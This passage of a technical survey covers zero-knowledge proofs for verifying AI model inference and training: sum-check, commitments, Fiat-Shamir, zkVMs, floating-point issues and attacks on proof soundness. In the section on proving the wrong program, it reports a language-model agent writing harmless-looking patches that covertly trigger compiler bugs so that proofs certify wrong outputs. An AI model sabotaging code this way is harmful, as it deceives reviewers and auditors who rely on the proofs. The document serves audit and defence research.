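In ordinary inference, nonlinear functions are a small part of the work. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, while applying ReLU to the result takes n² simple operations. In a proof, sum-check reduces the extra work for the matrix multiplication to about n², but each of the n² activations needs at least one lookup and usually some committed helper values. In Solberg's 16,384-token example, there is only about one lookup for every 750 multiplications by a weight, but the full record of the computation still has about 6 × 10¹¹ committed numbers, too many to fit in the memory of the GPU or its host computer.

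Long inputs make this worse because softmax applies to a score for each pair of tokens, so its lookups grow with the square of the input length. At 16,384 tokens, each attention calculation in each layer involves about 134 million pairs.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured six provers and found that the slowest step depended on the proof system and the input length, so lookups do not always take the most time. In proofs of fine-tuning, the time spent opening the commitments to the model's fixed weights stayed nearly the same from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values grew. Faster lookups would therefore help more with long inputs than with short ones.

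### Faster sum-check provers

Sum-check itself can also be a bottleneck. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jolt, a system that proves that ordinary programs ran correctly, spends 65–70% of its proving time on sum-checks when a program runs for about a billion processor cycles. One multiplication in the 256-bit field that Jolt uses takes 40–100 cycles. The paper presents several ways to reduce the number of these multiplications and the time they take.

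Because the tables halve in every round, the first three rounds contain about seven-eighths of the work. The table entries often start as small integers, and only the challenges are large. The new prover keeps the small numbers separate from the challenges for as long as possible, so most of its early multiplications are between small numbers. It also adds up many products before taking the remainder modulo the prime, instead of taking it after each one. For sums of products of d polynomials, which occur in Jolt's lookup argument with d as high as 32, it reduces the number of large multiplications per term from about d² to d·log d.

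| Test | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two polynomials, 2²⁶ terms, with delayed remainders only | 5.3 s | 3.8 s | 1.39× |
| Main sum-check in Spartan, a component of Jolt, for 2,048 rounds of SHA-256 hashing | 5.9 s | 0.55 s | 10.9× |
| The same sum-check for 8,192 rounds | 121 s | 2.1 s | 57.9× |
| Sum-check in the lookup argument, degree 33 | 6.5 s | 3.0 s | 2.18× |

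The 57.9× figure overstates the algorithmic gain because the older prover was running short of memory. It used 50 GB at its peak, compared with 11.5 GB for the new one. Dao and colleagues also tested a prover that recomputes values instead of storing them. It needed only 0.018 GB beyond the program's own record, compared with 8.6 GB for the fastest version, but ran 2.7 times slower. The memory savings might justify the slower speed for a large model.

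Each speed-up in the table applies to one component. In the degree-33 test, the lookup sum-check fell from 39.7% of total proving time to 22.8%, which implies that total proving time fell by only about a fifth. The Spartan sum-check now takes 3–4% of Jolt's proving time, so speeding it up further would barely reduce the total.

The tests in Jolt used hashing programs, not neural networks, but quantised weights and activations are also small integers, so part of the gain should carry over. Solberg's prover already does the first round of every sum-check on small numbers, but he found that the more aggressive methods suit his equations less well because they would need coefficients from a larger field. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that once a GPU has accelerated sum-check, the commitment to all the intermediate values becomes the next bottleneck.

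## Making a short proof anyone can check, and choosing a proof system

To finish the sum-check example, the prover must show that the extension of the secret weights 1, 2, 3, 4 equals 17 at the point (3, 10). A polynomial commitment lets the prover do this without sending the weights. The Fiat-Shamir method replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes, so the prover can put the whole proof in one file that anyone can check.

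### Opening a committed table at one point

With a polynomial commitment, the prover publishes a short string that fixes a polynomial. The prover can later prove the polynomial's value at any point without revealing the rest of the polynomial.

The pairing-based version relies on division. If a polynomial equals 17 at (3, 10), subtracting 17 leaves a multiple of x − 3 plus a multiple of y − 10. For the weights,

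- (1 + 2x + y) − 17 = 2·(x − 3) + 1·(y − 10)

so the quotients are 2 and 1. If the prover claimed 18 instead, no quotients would make the two sides equal for every x and y, because at (3, 10) the right side is 0 and the left side is −1.

The verifier tests this equation at one point that nobody knows. Before any proof is made, someone picks a secret point, say (24, 30), publishes group elements that hide its coordinates in their exponents, and destroys the point. The prover uses these elements to compute a hidden form of the polynomial's value there, 79, which serves as the commitment. The verifier then uses pairings to check on hidden numbers that 79 − 17 = 2·21 + 1·20, where both sides equal 62.

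A prover who knew the secret point could cheat by claiming 18 with the quotients 1 and 2, because 79 − 18 = 61 and 1·21 + 2·20 = 61. The scheme is therefore sound only if someone destroyed the secret. Cryptographers call this preparation a trusted setup.

Hash-based commitments have no secret. The prover evaluates the polynomial at many points and builds a Merkle tree over the values. The verifier then needs evidence that the values come from a polynomial of low degree and are not arbitrary numbers. The usual test, called FRI, halves the polynomial again and again. Take

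- f(X) = 1 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³

The even powers have coefficients 1 and 3, and the odd powers have 2 and 4. For the challenge 5, the prover combines them into (1 + 5·2) + (3 + 5·4)·Y = 11 + 23Y, where Y stands for X², and commits to the values of this shorter polynomial. To check the step, the verifier opens f(2) = 49 and f(−2) = −23. Half their sum is 13, and a quarter of their difference is 18, so the shorter polynomial at Y = 4 should be 13 + 5·18 = 103. It is, since 11 + 23·4 = 103. After enough rounds, one number remains. To prove that f(r) = v, the prover runs the same test on (f(X) − v)/(X − r), which is a polynomial only if v is correct.

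### Replacing the verifier's challenges with hashes

In the method Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, the prover hashes the exchange so far and uses the hash as the next challenge. In the sum-check example, the challenge 3 would come from a hash of the program, the inputs, the commitment to the weights, the claimed sum 70 and the polynomial g₁. If the prover changes g₁ to fit a false sum, it gets a different challenge.

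A complete proof then takes three steps:

1. The prover commits to the values it wants to hide, such as the weights and the results of each layer.
2. It runs the sum-checks and lookups, deriving each challenge by hashing the statement, the commitments and all its earlier messages.
3. It opens the commitments at the points where the sum-checks end.

The verifier recomputes the hashes, checks each round and checks the openings.

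Working alone also lets a dishonest prover discard failed attempts. A live verifier gives it one try, so an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ is small enough. With hashed challenges, the prover can keep varying a message until a false proof passes, which would take about 2⁴⁰ tries and is feasible on ordinary hardware. Designers therefore aim for 100 or 128 bits of security, meaning that a forger needs about 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ operations.

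An auditor willing to take part can send its own random challenges instead. But the record of that exchange will not convince anyone else, because the auditor and the developer could have agreed on the challenges beforehand.

### Dividing a long computation

The prover usually has to store every intermediate value, which limits how large a computation it can prove at once. Halo2 is a proof system that lays out the computation as a table. *Towards Cost-Effective ZK-Rollups* (2025) notes that more rows require more proving time and memory, and that the row limit is a hard cap on what a circuit can process.

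Recursion gets around the cap. The prover splits the run into segments and proves each one separately. It then writes the verifier as a circuit and proves that the verifier accepted the segment proofs. If one proof covers the run from state A to state B and another covers B to C, the combined proof covers A to C, provided the circuit also checks that the two Bs match. The prover keeps combining proofs in pairs until one proof covers the whole run. It needs memory for only one segment at a time, and separate machines can work on different segments.

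Every join adds proving time. According to the documentation of Plonky3, a library for hash-based proofs, such a circuit has to repeat the work of checking the commitments, following the Merkle paths and computing the challenges. Standard hash functions need many constraints in this form. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) puts one SHA3 hash at roughly 150,000 constraints, so a verifier that computes 2,000 of them would need about 300 million. Designers therefore prefer hash functions made for field arithmetic.

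Folding avoids most of this work by merging two claims before proving either. Suppose the prover claims that 2 × 3 = 6 and that 4 × 5 = 20. It first sends the cross term 2·5 + 4·3 = 22. The verifier then picks a random r, and the two claims become one:

- (2 + 4r)·(3 + 5r) = 6 + 22r + 20r²

At r = 10, both sides equal 2,226. If the prover had claimed that 4 × 5 = 21, the two sides would be different polynomials of degree two, so they could agree for at most two values of r, whatever cross term the prover sent.

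Nova, which *VeriSBOM* (2026) describes as the first folding scheme, uses this idea for computations that apply the same function repeatedly. Merging adds a small, constant amount of work to each step, and the prover makes a full proof only for the last merged claim. Its memory use depends on the size of a step, not the number of steps. But Nova merges the steps in order, so the prover cannot spread them over many machines as easily as with recursion. The systems that *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* surveyed still used full recursion, and the paper lists folding at their scale as an open problem.

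### Proving ordinary programs

Developers make mistakes when they write a circuit by hand for each program. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) instead has one circuit that describes a processor, and the prover uses it to show that the processor ran a given program correctly. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A developer writes the program in an ordinary language, almost always Rust, and compiles it for RISC-V, an open instruction set. The zkVM runs the compiled program and records every instruction and memory access. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes this record as a table with one row per clock cycle and one column per register. The prover shows that each row follows from the previous one according to the processor's rules. The verifier needs only the proof, the public inputs and outputs, and a fingerprint of the compiled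 program.

Google has used SP1, a popular zkVM, for something close to an audit. According to Tan and colleagues, Google used it to support its claims about the quantum resources needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography, without disclosing its improved designs.

Proving time grows with the number of cycles, but developers have reduced it quickly, concentrating on proofs for blocks of Ethereum transactions. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost fell by a factor of 45. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, July 2026) reports that OpenVM 2.1 proved 99% of blocks in 9.7 seconds or less, by its developer's own measurement.

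A zkVM is a poor fit for a neural network's matrix products, because it would need at least one cycle for each multiplication and lose the efficiency of Thaler's protocol. Many zkVMs have dedicated circuits for common, computationally heavy operations such as hashing, and a designer could add one for matrix products. SP1 also lacks floating-point instructions, so a program that uses floating-point numbers has to emulate them with integers. In an audit, a zkVM seems better suited to the program that marks a model's answers, which is short, ordinary code that may change from one test to the next.

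### Comparing the main families

The usual labels for proof systems mix two design choices. "Pairing-based" and "hash-based" describe the commitment, while "sum-check-based" describes how the verifier checks the computation. A sum-check system can use either kind of commitment. Its setup, its resistance to quantum computers and much of its proof size depend on which one it uses.

Groth16 and PLONK are two widely used pairing-based systems. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) explains that Groth16 needs a new trusted setup for every circuit, but has smaller proofs and shorter proving times. PLONK needs only one setup for all circuits up to a certain size. *ShadowPath* (2026) measured both on the same circuit, which checks the status of a digital credential, and PLONK took 12 times as long as Groth16 to generate a proof.

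STARKs are hash-based systems that need no setup. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) tested implementations of Groth16 and a STARK on four kinds of machine, including a Raspberry Pi. The STARK proof was about 180 times larger than the Groth16 proof, mainly because of its Merkle paths, though production systems produce smaller proofs than the test code did.

The table combines these measurements with Kadianakis's figure for Ethereum blocks and the GKR timings for one transformer block from *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*.

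| | Groth16 | PLONK | STARKs | Sum-check systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted setup | For each circuit | Once, up to a maximum circuit size | None | Depends on the commitment |
| Proof size | 484 bytes (credential check) | 1,352 bytes (credential check) | 68,564 bytes (four-machine benchmark) | About 2 kB for a million-term sum in a 256-bit field, plus the openings |
| Verification time | 7.55 ms (credential check) | 9.60 ms (credential check) | Grows slowly with the computation | 0.18 s (transformer block) |
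| Prover time | 2.1 s (credential check) | 25.6 s (credential check) | Under 10 s for 99% of Ethereum blocks, on target hardware | 41 s (transformer block) |
| Resists quantum computers | No | No | Believed to | Only with a suitable commitment |

Only the Groth16 and PLONK columns allow a direct comparison of speed, because the other measurements come from different workloads and machines.

A proof system that needs no trusted setup can still be too slow to verify. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) tested Bulletproofs, which need no setup, and got a proof of only 1,056 bytes. But verification took about 1.5 seconds for a statement with 73 constraints, and that time grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, which for a neural network has millions or billions of constraints.

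Proof size matters on a blockchain, where many computers have to download each proof. Developers can shrink a STARK by wrapping it in a pairing-based proof that the STARK was verified, but this reintroduces a trusted setup. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) ruled out such wrappers and asked for proofs under 300 KiB. Proof size matters less to an AI auditor, because even a proof of several hundred kilobytes is tiny next to a model's weights. The auditor can therefore choose a system without a trusted setup and focus on reducing proving time.

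### How many bits of security a hash-based proof has

Each spot check in FRI has some chance of exposing values that do not come from a low-degree polynomial. Designers choose the number of checks from an estimate of that chance, and many relied on an unproven estimate. If the committed list was twice as long as the polynomial required, they counted one bit of security per check, so 100 checks gave 100 bits. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) disproved several of the conjectures behind such estimates. The Plonky3 documentation now warns against the old formula.

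Kadianakis writes that a system advertised at 100 bits of security might have only 80. That would make a forgery about a million times easier, though it would still take a great deal of computation. The Ethereum Foundation responded by setting targets of 100 bits by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year for provable security, which does not depend on such conjectures. It also built soundcalc, a public tool that estimates a zkVM's security from its parameters. An auditor can ask for the same kind of calculation and reject a figure that rests on a conjecture.

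### Circuits with missing constraints

If a circuit's developer left out a constraint, a dishonest prover can choose values that the real computation would never produce, and the verifier will accept the proof. The verifier cannot detect this from the proof.

Neural-network circuits are prone to this because they contain many checks on ranges, signs and remainders. In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that redundant checks made up as much as 48.7% of the constraints in circuits from ezkl and zkml, two tools that turn a trained model into a circuit. Developers therefore have a strong reason to remove redundant checks.

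Removing redundant checks safely is difficult because one check may be redundant only while another remains. Suppose a circuit that works modulo 101 requires x + y = 10 and checks that x and y each lie between 0 and 10. Either range check is redundant, because it follows from the other one and the equation. But if a developer removes both, x = 50 and y = 61 also pass, since their sum, 111, equals 10 modulo 101. Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes a check only after proving that the remaining constraints imply everything the check enforced. It reduced proving time by 33.4% on average and by 72.8% at best.

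An auditor can demand formal verification, a mathematical proof that the circuit allows only the intended results, but this takes specialised labour. According to Veridise's *Matter Labs*, three analysts spent 21 person-weeks in early 2026 assessing the zkVM Airbender, using methods that included the formal-verification tool Picus.

A system with a correct circuit can still fail if its proof system is faulty. In September 2026, the blockchain payment protocol Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal. Tan and colleagues report that its circuit was correct and the bug was in the underlying proof software.

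Recursion can also introduce such errors, because a flaw in the circuit that checks earlier proofs can let a false segment into the final result. Kadianakis says that each zkVM team joins its proofs differently, with a lot of custom code in between. The foundation wants a formal argument for the soundness of each design by the end of 2026. An auditor can ask for that document and for an outside review that covers the recursive verifier, such as zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026).

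Independent implementations help find errors that one team overlooked. The auditing firm zkSecurity compared several zkVMs and found seven bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM. The Block's *Ethereum devs plan Layer 1 zkEVM rollout* describes a plan for the computers that validate an Ethereum block to check three independent proofs of it. An auditor could similarly ask for proofs from two unrelated systems, which would roughly double the computation needed for proving.

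### Proving the wrong program

A zkVM proof covers the compiled program, so a compiler bug can result in a valid proof for a program that doesn't match the developer's source code. Tan and colleagues collected 88 known compiler bugs that affect Rust programs. Of these, 48 led to a wrong output on SP1 and 46 did on Jolt.

Existing programs rarely trigger these bugs by accident. In 447 of 552 combinations of a program and a bug, the faulty compiler and the repaired one produced identical files. In the rest, the two compiled versions behaved identically on every input that Tan and colleagues tried. But someone who contributes code can trigger a bug on purpose. A language-model agent, at about $40 per project, wrote harmless-looking patches that triggered a known bug in 11 of 20 projects. Of the 12 successful patches, four produced a wrong output and eight made the program fail on a valid input.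 One of the four affected a photo editor, which would have certified an unaltered picture as a darkened one. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed these errors, because the source was correct.

In an AI audit, the developer might supply the scoring program and also profit from a wrong score. The auditor should therefore recompile the program with a compiler in which the known bugs are fixed, and compare the fingerprint of the result with the one in the proof. If the fingerprints match, none of the fixed bugs affected the program. This test cannot detect a compiler bug that only the attacker knows about.

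### A compromised setup

Anyone who kept the secret point from a trusted setup can forge proofs that look exactly like genuine ones. To reduce this risk, developers run a ceremony in which many participants take turns mixing their secrets into the published elements. The final secret stays unknown as long as at least one participant destroys the secret they mixed in.

An auditor can demand a public record of the ceremony, including each contribution and the evidence that it builds on the previous one. Anyone can use this record to check that the published elements are well formed, but nobody can check that a participant deleted a secret. The strongest protection is for the auditor to take part. With Groth16, the auditor would have to take part again whenever the circuit changed, which would be inconvenient for a developer that keeps altering its models. A single PLONK ceremony can serve many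 circuits.

### Weak use of Fiat-Shamir

If the software leaves a value out of the hash, the prover can compute the challenge first and choose that value afterwards to make the final equation hold.

The security firm OtterSec found this error in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In some of them, the missing value was part of the public claim, such as the program's output. According to OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), an attacker could have proved mathematically impossible statements in all six. The developers have since fixed the errors, usually within a week of the report, though Ceno's fix took about four months. Each fix needed only a line or two of code.

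OtterSec gives several reasons why this simple mistake keeps recurring. Academic papers tend to describe the version with a live verifier and leave the hashing to the programmer. The systems have several layers, and the developers of each may assume that another layer handles the hashing. Hashing also takes time, so developers are tempted to leave out values that seem harmless. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because they use an honest prover.

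An auditor can ask for a written list of every value in the proof and the public statement, showing where each one enters the hash. A second team can then write a verifier from that list and check that it produces the same challenges as the original. Some libraries automatically hash every value the prover sends. This prevents many mistakes, but the programmer still has to add the public inputs, the step Binius64 got wrong.

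### A weakness in correct Fiat-Shamir

The standard security argument for Fiat-Shamir treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is. Cryptographers had long known protocols that this difference makes insecure, but they had designed those protocols to fail. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found the same kind of failure in a standard system that combines GKR with a polynomial commitment. For any choice of hash function, a dishonest prover can design a circuit for which the verifier accepts a false statement. They also showed that, with a minor restriction, any circuit can be rewritten so that it computes exactly the same function but the verifier accepts a chosen false output. Security therefore depends on how the circuit is written as well as on what it computes.

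Khovratovich and colleagues told Polyhedra, the company behind the GKR-based system Expander, about the attack, and Polyhedra added countermeasures. More generally, the researchers advise keeping the permitted circuits too weak to compute the hash function, either by using a more complex hash or by making the circuits shallower and committing to some intermediate values. They do not know whether this is enough. The attack does not seem to apply where GKR proves only small, standard circuits, as in many lookup arguments.

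Khovratovich and colleagues call the result very concerning, while Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* considers the situation highly contrived and does not expect practical attacks. The concern is more serious in an audit than in many other uses, because the trainer may both write the circuit and want a false statement accepted. The auditor can reduce the risk by generating the circuit itself from a public description of the model. If that is difficult because the trainer keeps the architecture secret, the auditor can send its own random challenges instead, since the attack works only when a hash function generates them.

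## Floating-point arithmetic and repeatable runs

The proof systems described so far compute exactly in a finite field, but AI chips use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits. A sound proof can therefore be about a different computation from the one the chips ran.

### How rounding makes the order matter

BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it has room only for the even numbers. Suppose a chip has to add 256, 1 and 1:

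- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. The exact value of 256 + 1 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule breaks this tie in favour of 256. The same happens when the chip adds the other 1.
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.

In a finite field with more than 258 elements, both orders give 258. Chips usually keep running totals in FP32, a longer format with 24 significant binary digits, but the same problem appears there at 16,777,216.

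A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads. Programmers typically cannot control the order of these additions (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025, *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*), so the same program can give different results on the same machine.

Rounding also breaks Freivalds' check for matrix products. When a chip multiplies a row of three ones by a column containing 256, 1 and 1, adding from left to right in BF16, it gets 256. With a challenge of 3, the verifier compares 3 × 256 = 768 with the sum of 768, 3 and 3. That sum is 774 in exact arithmetic and 776 in BF16, so the verifier rejects an honest chip either way.

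### Proving a fixed-point copy

Most systems convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole-number multiples of a fixed step. *Efficiently Provable Approximations for Non-Polynomial Functions* (Sridhar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical approach. With a step of 1/16, 0.30 becomes 5/16 and 0.70 becomes 11/16. Their product is 55/256, which rounds to 3/16, or 0.1875, instead of 0.21. Real systems use smaller steps. After the conversion, sum-check and lookups work as usual, and the order of additions no longer affects the result.

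The proof establishes only that the fixed-point copy of the committed model gives the stated output, and the floating-point model may have given a different one. If the floating-point model scores answer A at 2.31 and answer B at 2.30, both scores become 37/16 in the copy, which may then choose B. When the proof is part of an evaluation, the developer can avoid this mismatch by deploying the fixed-point copy.

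Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the gap acceptable for inference but not for training, where the auditor wants to know that a particular sequence of GPU operations took place. A fixed-point rerun of the training would drift from the original because each step would start from slightly different weights. A trainer could avoid this by using integers from the start. The H100 can multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in 32-bit integers, so Freivalds' check would work directly. However, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that no frontier model is currently pre-trained entirely this way.

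### Encoding every floating-point operation

A circuit can also reproduce the chip's rounding. It splits each number into a sign, an exponent and its significant digits, multiplies the digits as whole numbers, lines up the exponents, adds and rounds. The proof shows that the committed weights and data give exactly the committed bits when the chip adds in the declared order. Of all the options, this gives the most direct evidence about the actual run.

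Floating-point arithmetic also requires large circuits. *Succinct Zero Knowledge for Floating Point Computations* (Garg, Jain and colleagues, 2022) cites a circuit of 8,854 gates for one 32-bit multiplication under IEEE 754, the usual floating-point standard. Shorter formats and purpose-built circuits greatly reduce this size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that multiplying two BF16 numbers and adding the product to an FP32 total takes about 90 constraints, with a plausible range of 50 to 150.

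Even at 90 constraints, a single matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, for 2,048 tokens, needs

- 2,048 × 16,384 × 16,384 × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹³ constraints

At an assumed speed of one million constraints per second on each GPU, 1,024 GPUs would need about 14 hours to prove this one product. The design therefore checks only a random sample of the entries.

The circuit must also match the hardware, or an honest trainer's proof can fail. Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3 add numbers in different orders and round differently, so each currently needs its own hand-built circuit. Nobody has settled how many test cases are needed to confirm that a circuit matches its chip.

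### Bounding the error of each operation

Numerical analysts usually do not require a particular rounding. They bound the error of each operation and then work out how far off the final result can be. Garg and colleagues built a proof system on this idea. If the exact result of an operation is *g*, the prover shows that the reported result *c* satisfies

- |c − g| ≤ δ · |g|

With δ = 1/256, both 256 and 258 pass as the sum of 256 and 1. The proof no longer shows which bits the chip produced, only that each operation was accurate to within δ. In return, a 32-bit multiplication takes 35 constraints and an addition takes 89. Garg and colleagues estimate that their prover is about 57 times faster than one that follows IEEE 754 exactly, although the proof is twice as long. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) also uses relative errors, to prove nonlinear layers in 64-bit floating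 point. In tests on standard image and text datasets, it reports circuits up to three orders of magnitude smaller for activation functions.

DeStefano, Golub and colleagues (2026), in *Spain*, a system presented at the OSDI conference, put the tolerance into the constraints themselves. Each equation has to hold only to within a threshold ε, so many operations become very short:

- For a division z = x/y, the prover shows that y · z ≈ x. An exact circuit needs dozens of constraints to limit the remainder.
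- To show that x ≥ y, the prover supplies a number *t* with t · t ≈ x − y. No such *t* exists if *x* is smaller than *y* by more than ε, because a square cannot be negative.
- For z = ReLU(x), it shows that s · s ≈ z − x, t · t ≈ z and (z − x) · z ≈ 0. Up to the tolerance, *z* is then at least *x*, at least 0, and equal to one of them.

Sum-check can handle a sum but not a maximum, so the prover proves the sum of the squared errors over all *m* constraints, and the verifier checks that it is at most ε². This ensures that no single error exceeds ε. An honest prover whose errors are all within ε can still fail, because *m* errors of size ε have squares that add up to mε². To be sure of passing, it has to keep every error below ε/√m. In a fluid simulation with up to 2²⁶ constraints, the verifier's threshold ε is 2⁻³⁴ and the prover's limit for each error is 2⁻⁴⁷, which is 8,192 times stricter.

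The calculation still ends in a finite field, but the verifier chooses the prime at random after the prover has committed to its numbers, so the prover cannot choose them to suit the prime. A false sum differs from the true one by a non-zero fraction, which becomes zero in the field only if the prime divides the fraction's numerator.

DeStefano and colleagues compared Spain with Otti, a prover for linear programs, and with zkGPT, which handles only GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For other tasks, they took constraint counts from ZKLP, an earlier floating-point prover, and ran them on software similar to Spain's. All tests used a single processor thread.

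| Computation | Direct computation | Comparison prover | Spain's prover | Spain's verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 0.30 s | 9.9 s (Otti) | 0.32 s | 0.03 s |
| Fluid simulation, 16 × 16 grid | 0.013 s | 920 s (ZKLP counts) | 17 s | 1.9 s |
| GPT-2, 32 tokens | 0.44 s | 45 hours, estimated (ZKLP counts); 64 s (zkGPT) | 750 s | 78 s |
| GPT-2, 32 tokens, 16 runs | 7.0 s | 1,000 s (zkGPT) | 3.3 hours | 79 s |

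Across the tests, Spain needed 32 to 17,000 times fewer constraints than the general-purpose alternatives, and its prover was 8 to 2,700 times faster. The 2,700 figure is extrapolated, because the comparison proof for GPT-2 was too large to run. Spain was about 12 times slower than zkGPT, and proving a GPT-2 run took about 11,000 times as long as computing it on the same machine.

The verifier saved time on the linear program but not on GPT-2. Most of its work does not depend on the number of runs, so it would break even at about 180 runs if its time stayed near 79 seconds. Spain is also not designed to provide zero knowledge, so a developer that wants to keep its weights secret could not use it in its current form.

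Spain's proof establishes that the program could have produced the output with an error of at most δ in each operation. For the GPT-2 tests, δ was 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and the prover computed in quadruple precision, with about 34 decimal digits. Rounding a number just above 1 to BF16 can change it by 2⁻⁸, so the record of an ordinary BF16 run would fail at these settings. The operator would have to repeat the computation at higher precision, and the proof would cover the repeated run instead of the original.

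### Why small errors in every layer are not enough

DeStefano and colleagues bound the error of each operation and leave the accumulated error to numerical analysis. In *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, Zamir (2026) shows that a verifier can't skip this analysis. He considers a verifier that checks whether each layer's reported output follows from the previous layer's reported output to within a fixed tolerance.

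Zamir proves that for any ReLU network with bounded outputs, there is another network that gives the same outputs under exact arithmetic, but for which this verifier could accept any final output in the same range. In his example, weights of ordinary size and a tolerance close to 16-bit rounding error are enough. Passing the check at every layer therefore does not guarantee a nearly correct final output.

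To avoid this, the network has to be stable, meaning that a small error in one layer stays small through all the later ones. Suppose each layer adds an error of at most 0.001 and multiplies any error it receives by at most *k*. After 20 layers, the total is at most

- 0.002 if k = 1/2
- 0.02 if k = 1
- about 1,050 if k = 2

The auditor needs evidence that the committed network itself is stable. Zamir warns against assuming that the network is natural, since the developer who builds it may want to cheat. Benchmark scores would not provide this evidence, because the two networks in his proof give identical answers.

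The weights are one possible source of evidence. In a ReLU network, *k* is at most the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one neuron. But a neuron with 16,384 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.01 has a sum of about 164, so this bound would be useless even for many networks that behave well in practice. A tighter bound would require analyzing the particular network in more detail.

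Zamir's theorem is about absolute tolerances, so it does not directly cover the relative tolerances that Garg and colleagues use. However, for programs without a rigorous error analysis, Garg and colleagues assume, as a heuristic, that a program unaffected by ordinary rounding will also tolerate any other errors within the same bound. This assumption is riskier when the prover designed the program.

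### Approximate sum-check

A protocol can also track how errors build up. In a Eurocrypt 2026 paper, Bitan and colleagues changed sum-check so that the verifier accepts each round if the two sides of the equation it checks agree to within a threshold δ. Both parties can then work directly in floating-point numbers, and the prover can add in any order that keeps the error small enough.

In ordinary sum-check, a false claim stays false unless a random challenge happens to make it true. In the approximate version, the error can shrink a little in every round. If it halved in each of 20 rounds, an error of 1 would end up at about one in a million, and a verifier whose threshold δ was larger than that would accept the claim. The chance of catching a false claim therefore depends on the ratio of δ to Δ, the error in the prover's original claim. If Δ is much larger than δ, the verifier is very likely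 to reject.

For a polynomial with *v* variables and degree *d*, Bitan and colleagues prove that the verifier catches an error with probability at least 1/2 if the error exceeds its own rounding error by a factor of roughly

- 2^O(vd) · vd

where O(vd) means at most a constant multiple of *vd*. A sum of *N* terms has log₂ N variables, so the factor grows as a power of *N*. The verifier has to compute with enough extra digits to make up for it.

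Fiat-Shamir weakens the protocol further, because a dishonest prover can retry each round separately and keep the attempts that reduce its error. If a live verifier accepts a false claim with probability *p* over *r* rounds, each attempt at a round succeeds with probability about p^(2/r) in the complex-number version. With p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 20 rounds, this probability is 2⁻¹⁰, so about a thousand attempts per round could be enough to get a false claim accepted.

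Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extend the method to layered circuits. Their protocol has two thresholds, Δ₀ and a larger Δ, for the distance between the claimed output and the exact one:

- If the distance is at most Δ₀, the verifier always accepts an honest prover.
- If it is more than Δ, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does.
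- In between, the protocol guarantees nothing.

The guarantee applies to the final output, so it avoids the problem that Zamir describes. Das and colleagues set the thresholds by working backward from the input, which the verifier can check itself. At each layer, they choose a threshold large enough that the verifier can still distinguish an output error above Δ from its own rounding error. They also keep every challenge on the complex unit circle, where raising a number to a power never changes its magnitude.

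These thresholds require a very accurate prover. The number of bits that separate Δ₀ from Δ grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. For a circuit with 100 layers and 2³⁰ gates, the main term of the bound is about 38,000 bits if its unstated constant is 1, while an FP32 number has 24 significant bits. The bound is a sufficient level of precision, so less may work in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that the verifier would accept the output of an ordinary GPU run. The circuits also contain only additions and multiplications, so ReLU and softmax would need polynomial substitutes.

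The proof would establish that the claimed output is close to what the network would give without rounding. It would not show how the chips computed that output, or that they ran the declared program.

### Making a run repeatable

A tolerance cannot rescue a hash. If one bit of one weight differs, the Merkle root changes completely. A trainer that commits to values during a run and has to recompute them later must therefore get exactly the same bits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list what the trainer has to fix, besides the random seeds:

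- Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. Software libraries often contain several for the same operation and choose one at run time.
- The order of additions within each kernel, which otherwise depends on how the GPU schedules its threads.
- Communication between GPUs, because they add up one another's partial results and the order matters there too.

The cost was measured on Llama 7B with eight H100s. Each GPU held a share of the weights and processed its own share of the examples.

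| Sequence length | Ordinary step | Repeatable step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

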